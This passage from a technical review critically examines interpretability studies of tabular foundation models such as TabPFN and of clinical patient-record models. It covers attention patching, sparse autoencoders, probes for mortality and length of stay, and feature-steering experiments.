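$$\text{surprisal}_{ij} = -\log q_{ij}, \qquad \text{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{\text{surprisal}_{ij}}{\sum_c \text{surprisal}_{ic}}$$

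TabPFN v2 has 12 layers of 192 neurons, or 2,304 in all, so the most informative neuron for a diagnosis has a surprisal of log 2,304 = 7.74. A selectivity of 1 would mean that the neuron ranked last for every other diagnosis. For each task, Knauer and Rodner picked the pair with the best combination of the two scores:

| Prediction | Diagnosis group | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
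| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Only the first two results are statistically significant. The scores are also based on ranks, so they do not show how strong a relationship is. A surprisal of 6.13 means that the neuron was the fifth most informative about congenital malformations, which might still be very little information. Its selectivity of 0.73 implies that its surprisals for the 23 other groups add up to only about 2.3, or about 0.1 each on average. Roughly nine in ten neurons were therefore more informative about a typical one of those groups. The neuron stands out largely because it carries so little information about the other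 groups.

A congenital malformation is not a plausible cause of intensive-care transfer, since few adults who need intensive care need it for that reason. Among patients with such a diagnosis, the columns most closely related to the neuron's activity were intensive-care admissions in the past year, heart rate and hypothyroidism, so the neuron may respond to a general pattern of chronic illness. The combined task of predicting death or intensive care is also nearly the same, with 2,948 training rows against 2,712, yet the best pair there was a different neuron and a different diagnosis. Knauer and Rodner did not test whether changing the neuron changes the prediction. They report finding no true "grandmother cell", the neuroscientific term for a neuron that responds to only one concept.

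Their follow-up did not find the same diagnoses. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) present an interactive tool for searching neurons and concepts, and apply it to the same four tasks with the newer TabPFN-2.5. The tool scores mutual information instead of its rank, and tests significance by shuffling the diagnoses among patients. They also dropped narrower diagnosis codes with fewer than 100 cases. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly related to a diagnosis by both measures. For intensive-care transfer, the top pairs now involved mental and behavioural disorders, particularly depression. Neither congenital malformations nor transport accidents appeared among the top pairs for any task. The model, the measures and the data preparation all changed, so it is unclear which of these changes explains the different results.

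Some of the new pairs are easier to believe but less surprising. For example, one first-layer neuron responds to a code for fluid and electrolyte disorders, but the table already has an input column for these disorders. The neuron may simply be passing on that input.

### Attention among irrelevant columns

Attention weights show which columns a model draws on, without requiring concept labels. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) generated tables with two informative columns and added random ones until there were 512 columns in total. AUC stayed high throughout, and the two informative columns still received the most attention. In a smaller table with six random columns, attention fell mainly on the label in layer 3, spread across the columns in the middle layers, and settled on the two informative ones by layer 12.

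This pattern changed when Hu and Ghelichi added correlated columns. They kept the total at 512, but up to 128 of the columns were now nonlinear transformations of the two informative ones. AUC again stayed high, but the transformed columns drew attention away from the originals, and sometimes an original dropped out of the top two. In a hospital table with several related blood tests, attention could therefore be a poor guide to which test matters, even when the predictions are good.

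### Removing and restoring attention heads

Attention weights, like probes, leave open whether a component affects the prediction. Atharva Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, tested this in the regression version of TabPFN-2.5, which has 18 layers, each with three heads for attention across columns. One of their tasks was again *ab* + *c*. The other had 50 columns and a target made of 2,500 products, one for every ordered pair of columns, but these add up to the square of a single sum:

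$$\sum_{i=1}^{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50} x_i x_j = \Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{50} x_i\Bigr)^2$$

They found that patching a whole layer restored about 100% of the prediction at every depth, and took this as a sign of a highly distributed representation. The result holds by construction for any transformer, so it is no evidence about how TabPFN represents anything. Their ablations of single heads are more informative. The table gives each head's largest effect on the prediction, in standard deviations, and the layer where it occurred:

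| Head | *ab* + *c* | Square of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.023 (layer 15) |
| 1 | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.035 (layer 17) |
| 2 | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.074 (layer 16) |

Head 2 matters most on both tasks. Its effect peaks at layer 0 on the first task and at layer 16 on the second, a shift the researchers tentatively attribute to the second task's greater complexity. But ablating the head at layer 0 still had an effect of 0.066 on the second task, barely different from its effect on the first, and a late effect of similar size had appeared. It is also doubtful that the second task is more complex in the relevant sense, because the model only has to add 50 numbers and square the total. The first task needs a product of two different columns, which can be built from two squares: *ab* = ((*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)²) / 4.

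Concentrated attention was a poor indicator of a head's importance. At layer 0, heads 0 and 2 focused on a few positions to about the same degree, but ablating head 0 had almost no effect.

Even the largest effect is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This could mean that no single head matters much, or that other parts of the network compensate. When Balef and colleagues skipped a whole middle or late layer, later layers usually compensated and the predictions recovered. The predictions did not recover when they skipped the first layer. Similarly, Biloš and colleagues found that skipping the first block's MLP in TabPFN v2 lowered the accuracy of an existing probe at layer 9 by 37.6 percentage points. A newly trained probe still recovered the labels better than chance, so some of the information had survived, but in a form that the rest of the network could not use.

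The results of patching the heads were less clear. On *ab* + *c*, all three heads restored similar amounts, at layers 13, 12 and 6. On the 50-column task, copying in the clean output of head 1 at layer 17 or head 2 at layer 13 moved the average prediction further from the clean one. One head's clean output may not fit with the corrupted state of the rest of the network.

To trace where information travels in the row, the researchers ran a patching experiment in which they corrupted *b* and restored the attention output at one position at a time. In the first five layers, one of the input positions restored the prediction fully and the placeholder restored almost nothing. By layer 13 the placeholder restored more than that input position, and by the last layer it restored about 100%.

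The paper labels the three input positions *a*, *b* and *c*, but these labels are doubtful. According to its appendix, preprocessing turns three columns into seven, which the model groups in threes. The first two positions may therefore each hold a version of all three inputs, while the third may hold only an extra column that the software adds to identify the row. This would explain why the position labelled *c* had almost no effect.

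### From similar rows to a prediction

Biloš and colleagues tried to identify the algorithm that tabular foundation models use, and found that models with nearly equal accuracy seem to use different ones. They compared TabPFN v2 with two other models, TabICLv2 and Mitra. TabICLv2 compresses each row into one vector before comparing rows, while Mitra has a vector for each cell but keeps the labels in a separate slot.

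TabPFN v2 behaves as if it predicts by a weighted vote of the labelled rows. At layer 9, an unlabelled row's attention concentrates on a few labelled rows, with the largest weight averaging 0.925. If the fourth patient's weights on the three labelled patients were 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, and only the second had died, the vote would put her risk of death at 0.90. Across the 49 tables, such votes had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's predicted probabilities. The correlation was higher for tables with two classes (0.93) than for those with ten (0.80). A weighted vote also fits Mitra best.

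TabICLv2 behaves as if it averages the final vectors of the labelled rows in each class and assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average. This rule can give a different prediction from a vote dominated by the nearest row. Suppose each patient is a point on a line. Two survivors are at 0 and 10, two patients who died are both at 7, and a new patient is at 9. The vote predicts survival because the nearest patient is the survivor at 10. Comparing class means predicts death because 9 is closer to 7, the mean for the patients who died, than to 5, the mean for the survivors.

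The strongest evidence for the vote comes from an intervention on TabPFN v2. When Biloš and colleagues made attention at layer 9 uniform, so that every labelled row counted equally, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, the same as always guessing the most common class. In TabICLv2, removing any one of the 12 layers that compare rows lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, but making attention uniform in all of them lowered it by 29. This shows that TabICLv2 needs selective attention somewhere in these layers, but not that it computes class means.

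They also applied each rule to the other models' activations:

| Model | Its own accuracy | Weighted vote | Class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.523 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.854 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.769 |

The class-mean rule fits TabICLv2 very closely. Its failure on TabPFN v2 is harder to interpret, because the rule compares averages of labelled rows with unlabelled rows, and TabPFN v2 may encode the two kinds of row differently. The vote also fits less closely than the conclusions suggest. Biloš and colleagues wanted a rule's accuracy to be within 3 points of the model's, and they say Mitra's vote misses this standard with a gap of 4.5. The average gap for TabPFN v2 is 5.0, though its vote met all their criteria on 40 of the 49 tables.

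If the rules are right, they should predict how each model fails. A model that uses a vote should do worse when someone flips the labels of the rows closest to all the others. A model that uses class means should do worse when someone replaces every value with its rank in the column, because this destroys the distances. On 24 tables, flipping the labels lowered performance by 3.7 points for TabPFN v2, 3.3 for TabICLv2 and 2.8 for Mitra. Replacing values with ranks lowered it by 8.0 points for TabPFN v2, 10.1 for TabICLv2 and only 0.4 for Mitra, which already converts its inputs to a rank-like scale. Both changes hurt TabPFN v2 and TabICLv2 more than an ordinary neural network trained on the same altered data, which suggests that these two models depend on similarity between rows. But each change hurt the two about equally, so the results do not show that one uses a vote and the other uses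 class means.

The paper says that the rules reveal what each model actually computes, but elsewhere it says that they "are not claims about internal computation". The second description fits the evidence better, except for TabPFN v2's attention at layer 9, which the intervention shows to be necessary.

In TabPFN-3 there is no need to infer the vote, because its designers built one into the classifier. According to *TabPFN-3*, the predicted probability of class *k* is the share of attention that an unlabelled row gives to the labelled rows of that class, averaged over the heads:

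$$P(k) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\ \sum_{n\,\in\,\text{class }k} w_{hn}$$

where *w*ₕₙ is the weight that head *h* gives labelled row *n*, and *H* is the number of heads. Anyone can read off exactly how much each labelled patient contributed to this final sum. That is still only part of the explanation. The weights depend on all the earlier layers, which have already mixed the labels into the rows' vectors, so a patient can influence the prediction without receiving much weight in the vote.

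### Directions that change with the table

If the model constructs its rule from the labelled rows each time, it may have no fixed direction that represents a task. Atharva Gupta and colleagues draw this conclusion from a failed steering experiment. They took the average activation at layer 0 for rows generated by *ab* + *c*, subtracted the average for the same rows with *b* set to zero, and added multiples of the difference to the activations for new rows. The prediction error did not improve (0.0%), and random directions did no better. The direction was fairly consistent, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 between versions computed from separate sets of rows. In language models, by contrast, researchers have extracted directions that make a model perform a task without any examples.

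The experiment is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. It covers one task and one way of finding a direction, and the reported results come only from layer 0, where the model has barely begun to compare rows. The method is also poorly suited to this task in any model. Both *a* and *b* are symmetric around zero, so including the product raises the answer for half of the rows and lowers it for the other half, and adding the same vector to every row is unlikely to do both. The researchers found that averaging made the difference about 300 times shorter than it was for individual rows. Opposite changes cancelling out could explain this without reference to in-context learning.

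There are better reasons to expect some directions to change with the table. The column vectors are random, and "class 1" can mean death in one table and a type of wine in the next. Other directions have to stay fixed. TabPFN v2 uses the same output weights for every table, so the placeholder's final vector must encode the answer in the same way each time. Balef and colleagues' results suggest that this common format begins earlier, because decoders they trained on synthetic tables could read predictions from the intermediate layers on real ones. Steering has also worked in time-series models, where a study cited by Aviral Gupta and colleagues found directions for trend and seasonality. A fairer test for TabPFN would generate many tables from each of two formulas, compare the activations for identical test rows at several layers, and add the difference to the activations for a new table.

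A sparse autoencoder could search for such directions without a list of formulas to compare, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published one trained on TabPFN, TabICL or Mitra. The nearest is XNNTab, which Elhadri and colleagues built on networks trained on a single table. Training a sparse autoencoder on a tabular foundation model is feasible, since TabPFN v2's vectors have only 192 numbers and the program that generates TabICL's synthetic training tables is public. It would need activations from many tables, and researchers would have to check that a feature labelled, for example, "unusually high for its column" responds the same way to a table of patients and a table of alloys.

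## Models of patient records

Several teams trained sparse autoencoders on models of patient records in 2026. These models suit the method better than most tabular models do, because only a few of the possible events occur at any point in a patient's history. But every event code already has a medical meaning, so a feature labeled "raised troponin" may only repeat the latest input token. Researchers have to show that it represents more than that token.

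Sainsbury and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders at ten depths of FlatASCEND, the small transformer that continues a sequence of coded events. The depths ranged from the starting vectors (layer 0) to the final output. Each autoencoder had 3,072 features, with 16 active per token. The records came from MIMIC-IV, INSPECT (about 19,000 outpatients) and eICU (intensive care in 208 hospitals).

In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller transformer, with two layers and 2.2 million weights, on the first recorded date of each diagnosis for 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. The model predicts hidden events from the rest of a person's history, which typically has only eight events. Its two dictionaries contain 7,712 working features, with 15 to 21 active per token, and explain more than 99.7% of the variance. FlatASCEND's dictionaries explain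 85% to 90% at layer 6 but more than 97% after the first layer, so depth probably accounts for much of the gap between the two models.

### From single codes to groups of codes

In FlatASCEND, features respond to more kinds of token at greater depth. Sainsbury and colleagues measured this on INSPECT:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on a single token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
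| Features confined to one category, such as drugs | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Sainsbury and colleagues describe this as a progression from tokens to clinical concepts. The layer 0 result is almost inevitable, because attention has not yet mixed in the rest of the patient's history. By layer 6, each vector also carries information about earlier events, so a feature can be active on thirty token types just because they occur in similar patients. Attention in an untrained transformer would mix tokens too, and they do not report using one as a control.

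Sainsbury and colleagues also found that 92.2% of the layer 6 features draw more than half of their activity from one category. This is a weak test of coherence. The categories are as broad as "laboratory results" or "drugs", so, as the researchers acknowledge, a feature can pass without representing a single concept.

Individual features are more persuasive. One MIMIC-IV feature is most active on troponin values in the highest fifth, and also responds to high white-cell counts and electrolyte replacement. It predicted death better than any other single feature. Another responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, the combination doctors use to sedate patients on ventilators. Others respond mainly to one code, including a feature with 84% of its activity on warfarin.

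*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, makes a stronger claim about another model trained on MIMIC-IV. It reports that the features form a clinical ontology different from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard system of diagnosis codes, and that some single features are candidate matches for known syndromes. A feature that detects a syndrome would be more useful than one that detects a diagnosis code, because a syndrome is a pattern across several findings. The researchers checked the features against held-out groups of ICD diagnoses. Agreement with those groups supports the features' labels but cannot show that the features organise medicine differently from ICD.

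### What the diagnoses already imply

Suppose a feature is active mainly on acid reflux, and many of the patients who activate it also have gastritis. The feature may combine the two conditions, or gastritis may simply be common among people with reflux. Antal and colleagues separate these possibilities by working out what the activating diagnoses already imply:

$$Q_f(b) = \sum_t \pi_{ft}\,B_t(b)$$

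Here π_ft is the share of feature *f*'s total activity that falls on diagnosis *t*, and B_t(*b*) is how often diagnosis *t* has context *b* in the whole cohort. The context can be another diagnosis, an age band or a month. For example, a feature might have 80% of its activity on reflux and 20% on hiatus hernia. If gastritis accompanies 30% of the reflux events and 40% of the hernia events, the expected share is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 32%. An observed share of 32% would mean that the feature carries no extra information about gastritis, even if only 8% of the cohort has it.

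By this standard, many features add little information beyond the diagnosis codes they respond to. Simple rules of the form "the token is this diagnosis" describe 2,037 of the 7,167 features with enough activity to analyse. Of those 2,037, only 17.5% had a companion diagnosis whose rate differed from expectation by more than five percentage points, and 12.2% had a distribution of ages, dates or similar characteristics that differed clearly from expectation.

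One real reflux feature adds information about gastritis or duodenitis. Reflux accounts for 98.6% of its activity, and 99.6% of its activity falls in patients who also have gastritis or duodenitis, against an expected 31.2%. Antal and colleagues tested the feature by editing patient histories. Adding an earlier gastritis code to 128 histories activated it in 98.4% of them. In the deletion test, only 42 of 128 histories had an earlier gastritis code to delete, and the other 86 went through unchanged. The feature stayed active in 68% of the 128, so it switched off in 41 of the 42 histories that changed.

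The rule "the token is reflux and the patient has gastritis" predicts the feature's activity almost perfectly, so the feature carries more information than the reflux code alone but no more than the two codes together. It resembles the "blue square" feature that a sparse dictionary can learn from a network that stores colour and shape separately. The edits show that gastritis affects the activation at the reflux token, but not that the model treats the combination as a unit.

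Another feature is active mainly on 1 July, apparently a placeholder for unknown dates, and self-reported illnesses account for 98.6% of its activity. Moving these events to 15 June switched the feature off completely, and moving other events to 1 July switched it on in 90.6% of cases. Counting events per day would reveal the peak on 1 July, but not that the model had learned to respond to it. A model that treats 1 July as a sign of self-report could make errors on hospital data, where the date has no special meaning.

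A feature for asthma in spring is less clear-cut. It is more active in April and May than asthma diagnoses alone would imply, but moving its events to February left it active in 74.2% of cases. It seems to be a general asthma feature that is more active in spring.

### Plain coordinates as a baseline

Antal and colleagues also asked whether the sparse autoencoder was necessary. They used four simpler methods that give each token a few active entries, and searched for short rules that predict when each entry is active. A rule scores 1 if it predicts activity perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance.

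| Representation | Median rule score | Share of variance missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.699 | 0.2% |
| Plain coordinates above a threshold | 0.751 | 80.9% |
| Principal components above a threshold | 0.636 | 78.6% |
| Another learned dictionary with TopK | 0.300 | 7.5% |
| Random directions with TopK | 0.220 | 67.2% |

The activation's individual coordinates are easier to describe than the typical sparse autoencoder feature. This is surprising if one expects meaning to lie in directions, with coordinates no more meaningful than other directions. The autoencoder's features are nearly as easy to describe, and they have the advantage of also reconstructing the activation. The comparison slightly favored the autoencoder, which had 18.3 active entries on average, against 14 for the others.

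The random directions came from the trained model, so they cannot show how much of the result depends on training. An autoencoder could probably find many single-diagnosis features in an untrained transformer too. Features that depend on a patient's other diagnoses would be a better test of what the model learned.

### How the end of a stay reveals the outcome

If features capture clinically important patterns, they should help to predict outcomes. Sainsbury and colleagues averaged each patient's layer 6 features over all tokens and fitted a logistic regression to predict death. They did the same with the dense representation and with simple counts of each code. The table gives the AUC for each:

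| Records used | Sparse features | Dense representation | Code counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU, whole stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The near-perfect scores for whole stays are misleading because the probe can use events recorded shortly before the outcome, a problem researchers call outcome leakage. If a patient dies on the ninth day, for example, doctors may have stopped treatment and ordered comfort care on the eighth, and the last blood tests may show organs failing. These events come too late to help a doctor who wants a prediction on day two.

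The leak may be even more direct. Sainsbury and colleagues removed the death token from the code counts, but they describe no such step for the other two representations. If the token stayed in the sequences, one feature that detects it would be enough for an AUC close to 1. This would also explain why sparse features do best on whole stays, since averaging preserves a clean signal from a single feature.

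The ranking changes when only the first 48 hours of data are used. On MIMIC-IV, the sparse features do worse than both the dense representation and counting codes. On eICU, the sparse and dense representations differ by 0.009, which is well within the uncertainty, and both do better than counting codes. The dense representation also does better on INSPECT, for deaths within three years, but that result is based on only 41 deaths.

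A time window does not remove every leak. It still includes the final events of patients who die within 48 hours, unless researchers exclude those patients. MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes come from billing after discharge, so they can also leak later information if they appear at the start of a stay in the data.

### Whether sparse features lose length of stay

Sainsbury and colleagues found that, on whole records, sparse features predicted death better but length of stay worse. They suggest that sparsity keeps discrete events, such as "receiving vasopressors" (drugs that raise blood pressure), and discards the small activations that encode graded quantities.

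Sainsbury and colleagues' main evidence comes from INSPECT, where they varied K, the number of active features. The dense representation predicted length of stay with an R-squared of 0.673. For the sparse features, R-squared was 0.133 at K = 16, 0.069 at K = 64 and −0.152 at K = 128. They argue that if the limit on active features were discarding the information, a larger K should have narrowed the gap. They conclude that the sparse decomposition itself favours events over quantities.

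The algebra of the decoder suggests a different explanation. The decoder only adds up directions *d*ᵢ, weighted by the entries *f*ᵢ, and a constant *b*, and averaging over tokens does not change this. For any linear probe on the averaged reconstruction, with weights *q* and constant *c*,

$$c + q\cdot\hat{h} = (c + q\cdot b) + \sum_i (q\cdot d_i)\,f_i$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the features, where feature *i* has weight *q* · *d*ᵢ. For example, suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), there are no constants, and the probe on the reconstruction has weights (2, 1). The equivalent weights on the features are 2 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If the entries are 3 and 1, the reconstruction is (3.6, 0.8), and both the probe on the reconstruction and the probe on the features give 8.

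A probe on the features can therefore match any linear probe on the reconstruction. The reconstruction improves as K rises, with explained variance of 0.848 at K = 16 and 0.939 at K = 32, and it should be better at K = 128. The score of the best possible feature probe should then approach the dense score. The fitted probe's score moved away from it instead, so the fitting is the more likely cause.

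Overfitting would produce this pattern. The feature probe has 3,072 inputs, compared with 384 for the dense probe. A larger K makes more of the feature probe's inputs nonzero for each patient, which gives it more chances to fit noise in the training data. The analysis of death on the same records included 53 deaths. At INSPECT's death rate of 2.8%, that corresponds to about 1,900 patients, so the feature probe may have had more inputs than patients.

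The negative score supports the same conclusion. Sainsbury and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. With a strong enough penalty, it predicts roughly the average for everyone and scores about 0. A score of −0.152 suggests that the penalty was too weak, although a few extremely long stays could also cause it. The researchers tuned the penalty by cross-validation for predicting death but don't describe doing so for length of stay.

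Some information may be missing at K = 16, where the reconstruction leaves out 15% of the variance. One could test this by fitting the probe to the 384 numbers of the reconstruction and converting its weights with the formula above. If it scored close to 0.673, the features would have kept the information about length of stay. On MIMIC-IV and eICU, the gap was only about 0.03, so there is little loss to explain in intensive care.

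### A depression classifier rewritten in features

Antal and colleagues used the same algebra to explain a classifier, a technique they call decoder folding. The classifier was meant to identify treatment-resistant depression among 14,905 people with a history of depression. The records have no direct entry for this condition, so the researchers applied the label to the 968 people (6.5%) who had switched antidepressants at least twice after adequate courses. Because the label is based on prescriptions, it may include people who changed drugs because of side effects.

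The researchers summarised each person's reconstructed activations in 2,048 numbers and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers. They then converted its weights into weights on 32,768 feature inputs. The two versions gave the same scores to within 0.00001.

The reported metric is average precision, because only 6% of the test group were positive. It is higher when a model ranks true cases nearer the top. Random ranking would score about 0.06.

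| Input to the classifier | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, sex and birth year | 0.081 | 0.551 |
| Engineered clinical history | 0.111 | 0.625 |
| Features chosen and fitted directly | 0.119 | 0.632 |
| Reconstruction, folded into features | 0.124 | 0.643 |
| Dense representation | 0.127 | 0.655 |
| Finetuned recurrent network | 0.135 | 0.678 |

All of these classifiers are weak. The folded version did better than the engineered history, which adds summaries such as the timing and source of diagnoses, but the difference is within the uncertainty. The folded version also did slightly better than the version fitted directly to features. Fitting many feature weights may have caused overfitting, but the two procedures differed in other ways too. The classifiers used each person's complete history, including diagnoses made after the drug switches, so the results cannot show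 how well anyone could predict resistance in advance.

Folding makes the score easier to inspect. Antal and colleagues displayed ten features after grouping correlated inputs and removing those whose contributions largely cancelled out. Anxiety, back pain, obesity, chest infections and a feature for events dated between 1997 and 2005 raise the score. A feature associated with recording in primary care lowers it. A doctor might find the effects of the medical conditions plausible but worry that the date and primary care features reflect how clinics kept their records.

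The exact match between the two versions is not evidence that these are the right units. Any dictionary with a linear decoder, even one with random directions, can be folded, and each would give a different list. Seven of the ten displayed features had a counterpart in at least one of two other dictionaries, so another training run could produce a partly different explanation of the same classifier.

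### What happens when researchers change the features

Sainsbury and colleagues tested whether FlatASCEND uses its features, using the effect of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting and so raises a laboratory measure called INR. The model had partly learned this relationship. In earlier work, INR rose by 0.052 more, on the researchers' scale, in the histories it generated for patients on warfarin than in the comparison histories.

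They ablated features that respond to high INR results, generated new histories for 200 patients, and measured how much warfarin's effect changed. As controls, they ablated 10 to 20 random sets of features of the same size. In most of the experiments, they added only the effect of the edit to the activation, which cut the noise about 86-fold.

| Edit | Change from INR features | Range for random features |
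|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, full reconstruction | +0.034 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, difference only | −0.010 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, difference only | −0.039 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, stronger scaled edit | −0.140 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

A negative number means that warfarin's effect became weaker, as expected. But in all four experiments, the change from editing the INR features was within the range for random features. Sainsbury and colleagues call the results suggestive because the targeted change was larger than the random average in three of the four. The largest change, −0.140, is hard to read as support because removing an effect of 0.052 should change it by about −0.052, and −0.140 would more than reverse it. The stronger edit may have just disrupted the model, since editing random features also reduced the effect by 0.055 on average.

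The choice of features may have contributed to the failure. Features that respond to INR results already in the record are not necessarily the ones that carry warfarin's influence to future results. The warfarin feature would have been a more direct target.

Antal and colleagues had clearer results from steering. They hid a diagnosis, added the direction of a related feature and measured the model's score for the hidden diagnosis. Adding the direction raised the score for asthma, reflux and appendicitis, and subtracting it lowered the score. However, adding the direction also raised the score in people with no record of the diagnosis, at positions that held other diagnoses. The directions therefore push the model towards a diagnosis generally, not only where it was hidden. All three features were inactive at the hidden positions before steering, so the experiment does not show that the model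 normally uses them there.

The ICML study reports circuits in which syndrome features are built from simpler features in earlier layers. It also reports that patching a source feature has a measurable effect on its target. The patching result is better evidence of a mechanism than steering the final prediction, because it tests an intermediate step. Showing that a syndrome feature is composed of particular source features would also require measuring how much of its activity they explain together and whether unrelated features have similar effects.

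### A dictionary with time windows and sets of variables

Ordinary dictionaries describe one token at a time, but an illness can unfold over hours and involve several measurements. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) designed a dictionary that accounts for both. They applied it to five models that use data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death, readmission or a long stay. The data came from MIMIC-IV and its predecessor, MIMIC-III.

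They arrange a model's activations in a grid, with one cell for each hour and each of about 135 variables, such as lactate or heart rate. Each of the 1,280 dictionary entries works as follows:

1. The entry reads at most five variables and computes its activity for every hour.
2. A small network places up to four time windows, or "islands", where that activity is concentrated. A window centred on hour μ with width σ gives hour *t* the weight exp(−(*t* − μ)² / 2σ²). With μ = 30 and σ = 4, hour 34 gets a weight of 0.61 and hour 42 gets 0.01.
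3. The autoencoder keeps 128 windows per patient across all entries and rebuilds the activations from them, with each entry contributing to at most three variables.

After this training, a separate network learns to select, for each patient, the 64 windows that best reproduce the model's prediction. This distinguishes what the model represents from what matters for a particular prediction.

Some of the resulting entries look like clinical states. One combines high lactate, poor capillary refill and a drug that raises blood pressure, which suggests shock. Patients with this entry active had 6.6 times the odds of dying. Other entries include items that seem out of place. An entry for severe acidosis includes a type of insulin, perhaps because diabetic patients are common in that group. An entry for stable circulation includes a heart-failure marker that nobody had measured in any of the example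 patients.

Four experienced clinicians rated 30 labels that a language model had written for the entries. Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5, but they often disagreed about which labels were good. Agreement between pairs of clinicians ranged from 0.11 to 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They commonly objected to labels such as "cardiogenic shock" when the variables could not distinguish that type of shock from others. The clinicians saw the same examples as the language model, so their ratings do not test whether a label predicts activity in new patients.

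The entries also look coherent partly because training penalises an entry for mixing variables from different organ systems. Without the structural constraints, the share of an entry's weight on one organ system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%. An entry made up mostly of kidney variables is therefore partly a product of the penalty, which makes it weaker evidence that the model itself has a kidney concept.

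To test faithfulness, Yeo and colleagues ranked each patient's measurements by importance, changed the top 10% to 50%, and summarised how far the prediction moved. They changed measurements in three ways: replacing each with the patient's nearest value in time, deleting it, or replacing it with the typical value for that variable. Each cell below gives the score for their method, followed by the best score among the other methods:

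| Model | Nearest value | Deletion | Typical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | 0.086 / 0.063 | 0.197 / 0.191 | 0.092 / 0.100 |
| Same, with pretraining | 0.076 / 0.054 | 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.071 / 0.086 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 / 0.062 | 0.118 / 0.143 | 0.099 / 0.098 |
| BAT | 0.043 / 0.037 | 0.074 / 0.100 | 0.038 / 0.071 |
| STraTS | 0.016 / 0.071 | 0.067 / 0.252 | 0.015 / 0.106 |

Yeo and colleagues base their main claim on the nearest-value test, which they consider the most realistic. Their method performs best on four of the five models in that test, but on only two in the deletion test and one in the typical-value test. It does badly on STraTS in every test, which they attribute to that model blending information across variables. The method depends on identifying which variable each part of the activation belongs to.

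The time windows contribute little to these scores and mainly make the entries easier to read. Restricting each entry to a few variables matters much more, as removing that restriction lowered the faithfulness score by 58% to 75%.

They also had a language model write explanations of individual predictions. A second language model judged how well the explanations used clinical concepts, and those based on dictionary entries beat those based on a standard attribution method by 33 to 15, with two ties. Much of this advantage came from the entries' labels, and without them the dictionary no longer clearly beat attribution. A reader may therefore prefer the dictionary explanations because they use good medical vocabulary, rather than because they describe the model better.

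### Which features return after retraining

Sainsbury and colleagues trained FlatASCEND's autoencoders from three random seeds and found that 21% of features at layer 6 had matching directions in every pair of runs, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. They contrast this with the 30% reported for a large language model and suggest that FlatASCEND's small size and vocabulary explain the lower figure. But features have been more stable in small language models, and the matching criteria differed.

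Their results by depth suggest another explanation. At layer 0, where reconstruction is essentially perfect, only 42.3% of features matched. The dictionary has 3,072 features for a vocabulary of a few hundred tokens, and it can use 16 of them to reconstruct each token. Many different dictionaries could do this equally well, so training is unlikely to produce the same one each time. A smaller dictionary might be more stable, but they did not report stability for other sizes.

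Antal and colleagues report that 53% of features recurred in at least two of three runs. This percentage counts a feature once for each run in which it appears. For example, if one feature appears in all three runs and three others appear in one run each, half of the six copies recur, but only one of the four distinct features does. When each distinct feature is counted once, 29.9% of the features in UK Biobank recurred in at least two runs, and 17.7% appeared in all three.

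These figures are not directly comparable with Sainsbury's because Antal and colleagues matched features by a combined score that included their directions, the events that activated them and the rules that described them. The simplest features recurred most. Among features that indicate particular diagnoses, 77.2% had a counterpart in another run, while features that depend on a patient's other diagnoses were generally less stable. Researchers can therefore rely least on the features that could show something beyond the codes.

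Yeo and colleagues' dictionaries look much more stable. After retraining, 77% of matched entries shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% of random matches. It is less certain that matched entries were active in the same patients, because their activity had a correlation of only 0.41.

Yeo and colleagues also compared dictionaries from different models trained to predict death. Between 78% and 88% of the matched entries shared two of their three variables, at least as many as between two runs on the same model. They infer that the groupings come largely from the data. The penalty for mixing organ systems may also contribute, since it was the same for every model. Either way, an entry that contains both lactate and a blood-pressure drug reveals little about the particular model a hospital wants to understand.

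## Medical signals, images and cell data, and what the features are used for

Heart traces and scans contain no diagnosis codes, so a feature that tracks a medical concept in them can't just be repeating a code, as it could in patient records. This makes it better evidence of what the model has learned. Researchers want to use such features to find artefacts in a model, suggest scientific hypotheses and explain predictions to clinicians. For each use, it matters whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

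### Six models of heart traces

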